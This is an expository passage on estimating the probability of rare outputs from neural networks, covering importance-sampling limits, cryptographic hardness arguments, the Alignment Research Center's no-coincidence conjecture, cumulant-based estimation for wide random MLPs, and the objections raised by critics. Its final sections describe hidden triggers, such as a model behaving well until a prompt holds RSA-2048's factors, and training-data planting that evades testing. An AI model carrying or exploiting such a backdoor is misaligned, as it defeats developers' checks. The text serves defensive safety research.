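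The guarantee doesn't cover the other methods, because MHIS estimates its normalising constant from the same samples, GA-AMLS relies on a fitted distribution, and QLD assumes independence. Passing an unbiased estimate through a fitted function, as in the first comparison, also removes the guarantee. These estimates may be more accurate on average, but they can be too high as well as too low.

None of them gives an upper bound. Importance sampling shows the obstacle most clearly. If every possible triggering input has a weight of at most W, then Q produces the event with probability at least p/W, and n draws without a triggering input show with 95% confidence that p is below 3W/n. To get below 10^-9 with 65,536 draws, W has to be about 1/46,000, so Q must make every possible triggering input at least 46,000 times as likely as D does. Since Q's probabilities add up to 1, it can do this only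 for a set of inputs whose total probability under D is at most 1/46,000. The bound therefore requires a proof that no input outside this set triggers the output, which a search cannot provide.

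## When triggering inputs are hard to find but their probability may be estimated

An estimator based on search fails when the search finds no triggering input, but the number of triggering inputs can still be easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and it was designed to make it infeasible to find an input from its output. Suppose the rare output is a particular 256-bit string y. No known method finds a triggering input much faster than trying about 2^256 inputs. Yet p is easy to estimate. If we treat SHA-256 as a random function, it outputs y on any given input with probability 2^-256.

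### When the random-function estimate is accurate

If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the number N of triggering strings of m coins averages 2^(m−256), with a standard deviation of about the square root of that average. With 512 coins, N is about 2^256, and the estimate of 2^-256 for p has a relative error of about 2^-128. With 256 coins, N averages 1, and about 37% of target strings have no triggering input. With 200 coins, almost every target has N = 0, but for the rare target that has a triggering input, p is at least 2^-200, which is 2^56 times the estimate.

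Nobody has proved that SHA-256 behaves like a random function, but anyone can test it on more common events. If it does, a hundred million random inputs should produce about 95 hashes that begin with 20 zero bits. Extending the conclusion from 20 bits to 256 requires assuming that the function has no pattern that such tests and years of attempted attacks have missed.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an estimator with a small relative error for every input distribution could find triggering strings bit by bit. The random-function estimate is 2^-256 for both values of the next coin, so it can't be used to choose between them. It is accurate while many more than 256 coins are free and fails when fewer remain. An NP oracle is enough to estimate p, but some circuits don't need one.

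Independence can serve the same purpose as randomness. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability 10^-6, so the probability p that it returns 1 is 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 300 million samples for a relative standard error of 10%, because no sample has to meet all three conditions at once. Direct sampling would take 10^20. But if the conditions always occurred together, p would be 10^-6, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low.

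### Why no fast estimator works for every circuit

A pseudorandom generator G turns a seed of n random bits into a longer string, here 2n bits, that no efficient program can distinguish from truly random bits. Most cryptographers believe such generators exist. For a fixed string y of 2n bits, let the circuit f output 1 on a coin string x exactly when G(x) = y.

If y is random, p is almost certainly 0. G has at most 2^n different outputs and there are 2^(2n) possible values of y, so the chance that y is an output of G is at most 2^-n. If instead y = G(s) for a random seed s, then s is a triggering string and p is at least 2^-n.

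An estimator with a relative error below 1 would return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second. One could then test whether a string came from G by building the circuit for that string, running the estimator and checking whether the answer is 0. So if G is secure, no efficient estimator can have a relative error below 1 on all of these circuits.

The earlier NP-hardness proof shows only that every fast estimator fails on some circuits, which might be rare and hard to construct. Here anyone can produce hard circuits by drawing random seeds. An estimator that correctly returns 0 for almost all random y must also incorrectly return 0 for almost all planted y.

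Treating G as a random function gives an estimate of 2^-2n for every y. This is exactly the average of p over all 2^2n strings, because each seed has one output. But for n = 128, the estimate is at least 2^128 times too low for every planted string, so anyone who knows which strings were planted can choose cases where it fails.

The argument applies only to probabilities below about one over the estimator's running time, since sampling can estimate larger ones. With a 30-bit seed, a computer can try all of the roughly one billion seeds, but an estimator that needed only a million runs of the circuit would still detect a planted seed a thousand times faster, which nobody knows how to do for a good generator. For circuits in general, it is therefore reasonable to hope only to match random sampling, and an estimator must use some structure of the circuit to do better.

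### Advice instead of an oracle

The planted circuit does have a short explanation, the seed s. Anyone given s can check in one run that p is not 0, though finding s is infeasible. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, he would expect there to be an explanation.

A precise version is the conjecture in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so that different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker, which reads a circuit and an advice string, meets two conditions:

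1. For every circuit with the property, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes the checker accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes the checker accept.

The property is surprising because 2^2n inputs end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random function, each of them gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^-n. The expected number of inputs that do so is 2^n, and the chance that there are none is about e^(−2^n), or about 10^-445 for n = 10. Yet the circuit that flips every bit has the property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

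An NP oracle would decide the property with one question, since a single input can show that a circuit lacks it. Without an oracle, the question is coNP-hard. Take any circuit F with n input bits, and build a circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves all of them unchanged if F(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if F(x) = 0. An input whose last block is zero keeps it at zero exactly when F(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the property exactly when F has no satisfying input. (The Center's own footnote prints "satisfiable" here by mistake.)

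The conjecture requires less than an oracle can do. The advice must exist, but it need not be efficient to find, and the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property. The Alignment Research Center notes that if the checker could never accept such circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

Some wrong acceptances are probably unavoidable. By the same kind of estimate, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The checker has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, but the unchanged bits may be the only structure it can use to recognize them, so it will probably also accept some that lack the property.

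The conjecture is unproven, and the Center thinks it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A developer with such a checker and suitable advice would have evidence that a rare output never occurs, though weaker evidence than a refutation. The 99% figure applies to random circuits, so it gives no protection against a network that someone has designed to make the checker accept.

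### The 2024 experiments and the matching sampling principle

Wu and Hilton wanted methods that still work when search fails to find triggering inputs. They also wanted estimates that don't come from search because these would give developers a new way to train models. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them. But in the 2024 experiments, the search-free methods performed worse than importance sampling.

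David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025, argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that this was a negative result for the Center's approach. His criticism fairly describes the first comparison, but Parulekar and Liu's later comparison reversed the ranking. Neither included a trigger like the hash, for which search-free methods would have the clearest advantage.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton acknowledged that importance sampling currently does better than the search-free methods, but pointed out that they still beat naive sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks and set itself a standard it calls the matching sampling principle. In *Competing with sampling*, the principle is that every network architecture has an estimator that does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of compute. The estimator may use an explanation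 of the particular network, which can be about as long as the network's list of weights.

The network takes a context c and a random input x, and the task is to estimate the average output over x. For any number of samples k, the estimator may use about as much compute as k runs of the network. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, must be no larger than that of averaging k random runs. The explanation can't simply contain the answer, because one short explanation has to work for all contexts.

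The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word the Center has not formally defined. Informally, it must derive its answer from the network's structure and never assume that unseen inputs resemble those it has tried. Suppose a rough analysis of a circuit suggests an average output of 0, but the circuit outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred inputs and return 100/2^m, unless it had an explanation of why the circuit outputs 1.

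For rare events, the principle alone guarantees very little. The average of k random runs has a mean squared error of about p/k, whereas always guessing 0 has a squared error of p², so guessing 0 beats sampling when p is below 1/k. A useful estimate of p = 10^-9 with a budget of a million runs would need a much smaller error than sampling gives. The Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator that uses networks' structure to match sampling on all of them would far outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. This is plausible, but the principle doesn't imply it.

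### Following a distribution through a network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached this standard for one type of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) repeatedly multiplies its signals by a matrix of weights and applies a function such as ReLU to each result. The weights in these experiments are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are normally distributed. The algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

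The method tracks the distribution of the signals from layer to layer using cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are 0 for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the signals' distribution is from normal.

A tiny network shows the method with means and variances only. Let x1 and x2 be independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the first layer compute

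a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

Both sums are normal with variance 2, and they are independent. Standard formulas then give a1 and a2 a mean of 0.564 and a variance of 0.682 each. The next unit computes ReLU(a1 − a2/2). The difference inside it has mean 0.282 and variance 0.852, which are exact apart from rounding. The next step approximates this difference as normal, which gives an average output of 0.526. The true value is 0.456, so the estimate is 15% too high.

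The error arises because the difference is far from normally distributed. In a wide network, each unit sums hundreds of signals, so its distribution is much closer to normal, and tracking higher-order cumulants corrects most of the remaining error. The algorithm uses exact formulas to calculate how weight matrices change the cumulants. For ReLU and similar activation functions, it uses a polynomial approximation that is most accurate where the signal usually lies.

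Dropping small terms is safe for pairs of different units, whose covariance shrinks as the network gets wider, but not for a single unit, whose variance does not shrink. The algorithm therefore calculates the powers of each unit's signal separately. When the team removed this step and a related correction, the error no longer fell with width.

If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/width^K. At width 256, the third-order cumulants contain about 2.8 million distinct numbers, but a compressed representation reduces the compute needed to track them. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the compressed algorithm needs less compute than random sampling by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mainly used ReLU.

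For the same number of arithmetic operations at width 256, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. When compared by running time instead, the algorithms often did worse than sampling, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that the team hadn't tried to optimise.

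According to *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the Alignment Research Center's methods also compete with sampling on random 3-SAT formulas and on the permanents of random matrices. On average, a formula with c random clauses of three variables is true for a fraction (7/8)^c of assignments. For the three-clause formula of the first section, this gives 0.67, compared with the true value of 0.625. An estimator that competes with sampling has to account for such differences between formulas. All of these results are averages over random instances, so they don't conflict with the hardness of counting in the worst case.

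### Small probabilities in random networks

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on rare events. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They used 205 random networks of width 256, each with three ReLU layers before the threshold, and grouped them by how rare the event was. They tracked cumulants up to third order.

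The algorithm used as much compute as 5,695 random samples, which would be enough to detect events with probabilities above about 2 × 10^-4. For events 100 times rarer, around 2 × 10^-6, its typical relative error was still under 30%. It outperformed sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities fell to around 2 × 10^-8, nearly 10,000 times smaller than sampling could detect.

Estimating this probability is hard because a small error in a distribution's width causes a large error in its tail probabilities. A normal signal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 exceeds 3 with probability 10^-9. If the estimate of the standard deviation is 2% too high, the estimated probability doubles.

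But this is also a favourable test, because the event depends on whether the sum of many weak signals crosses a threshold. Gradient search would probably find triggering inputs for these networks easily. The result is therefore evidence about the method's efficiency, but it doesn't show that the method works where search fails.

### Trained networks and hidden triggers

The method depends on the weights being random. In a trained network, a few particular high-order cumulants may matter more than all the low-order ones, and the algorithm would miss them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

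The Alignment Research Center hopes to supply advice about which cumulants to track, and to update that advice with every training step. The advice might describe a more structured random distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. The Center acknowledges that this idea doesn't quite work as stated, because a network could, for instance, begin by computing a function of its own weights that is hard to invert.

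Following the training process is essential to the plan because the finished weights may not reveal what the network does. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, gives the example of obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that its code reveals as little as possible. The planted seed is a simpler example, because y alone doesn't reveal that anyone planted a seed. But a program that follows the process of drawing s and computing y can record s as the explanation. In the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining program follows the whole training run, uses about as much compute as the training itself, and has to match sampling on average over training runs.

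Watching the training wouldn't help if an attacker chose s in private and put only y into the training data. Matolcsi discusses a similar trigger proposed by Paul Christiano, who founded the Center. A model behaves well until a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any input distribution that testers can construct today gives those factors an astronomically small probability. Even a correct estimate of p would then be too small to influence training, and it would no longer apply once someone factored the number. The Center acknowledges that it would need to handle input distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

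Matolcsi's other main objection is that the probability of misbehavior on real data can depend on correlations in what users write, and the model's weights needn't contain any information about these correlations. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of misbehavior is 8 × 10^-12. If they always occur together, it is 25 million times higher. The construction in the second section avoids this problem only by replacing real users with a program.

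In the discussion below Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one of the Center's researchers conceded that no realistic application can avoid this problem, because real models learn from real data. A researcher who had since returned to the Center replied in 2026 that the plan had become clearer. The estimator would learn facts about the data by observation but would have to derive everything about the network's computation. For example, it should predict how much losing the queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out games would. Such claims are at least testable, but according to the researcher who wrote the "Mike's-Eye View" reports, the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and turning it into advice.
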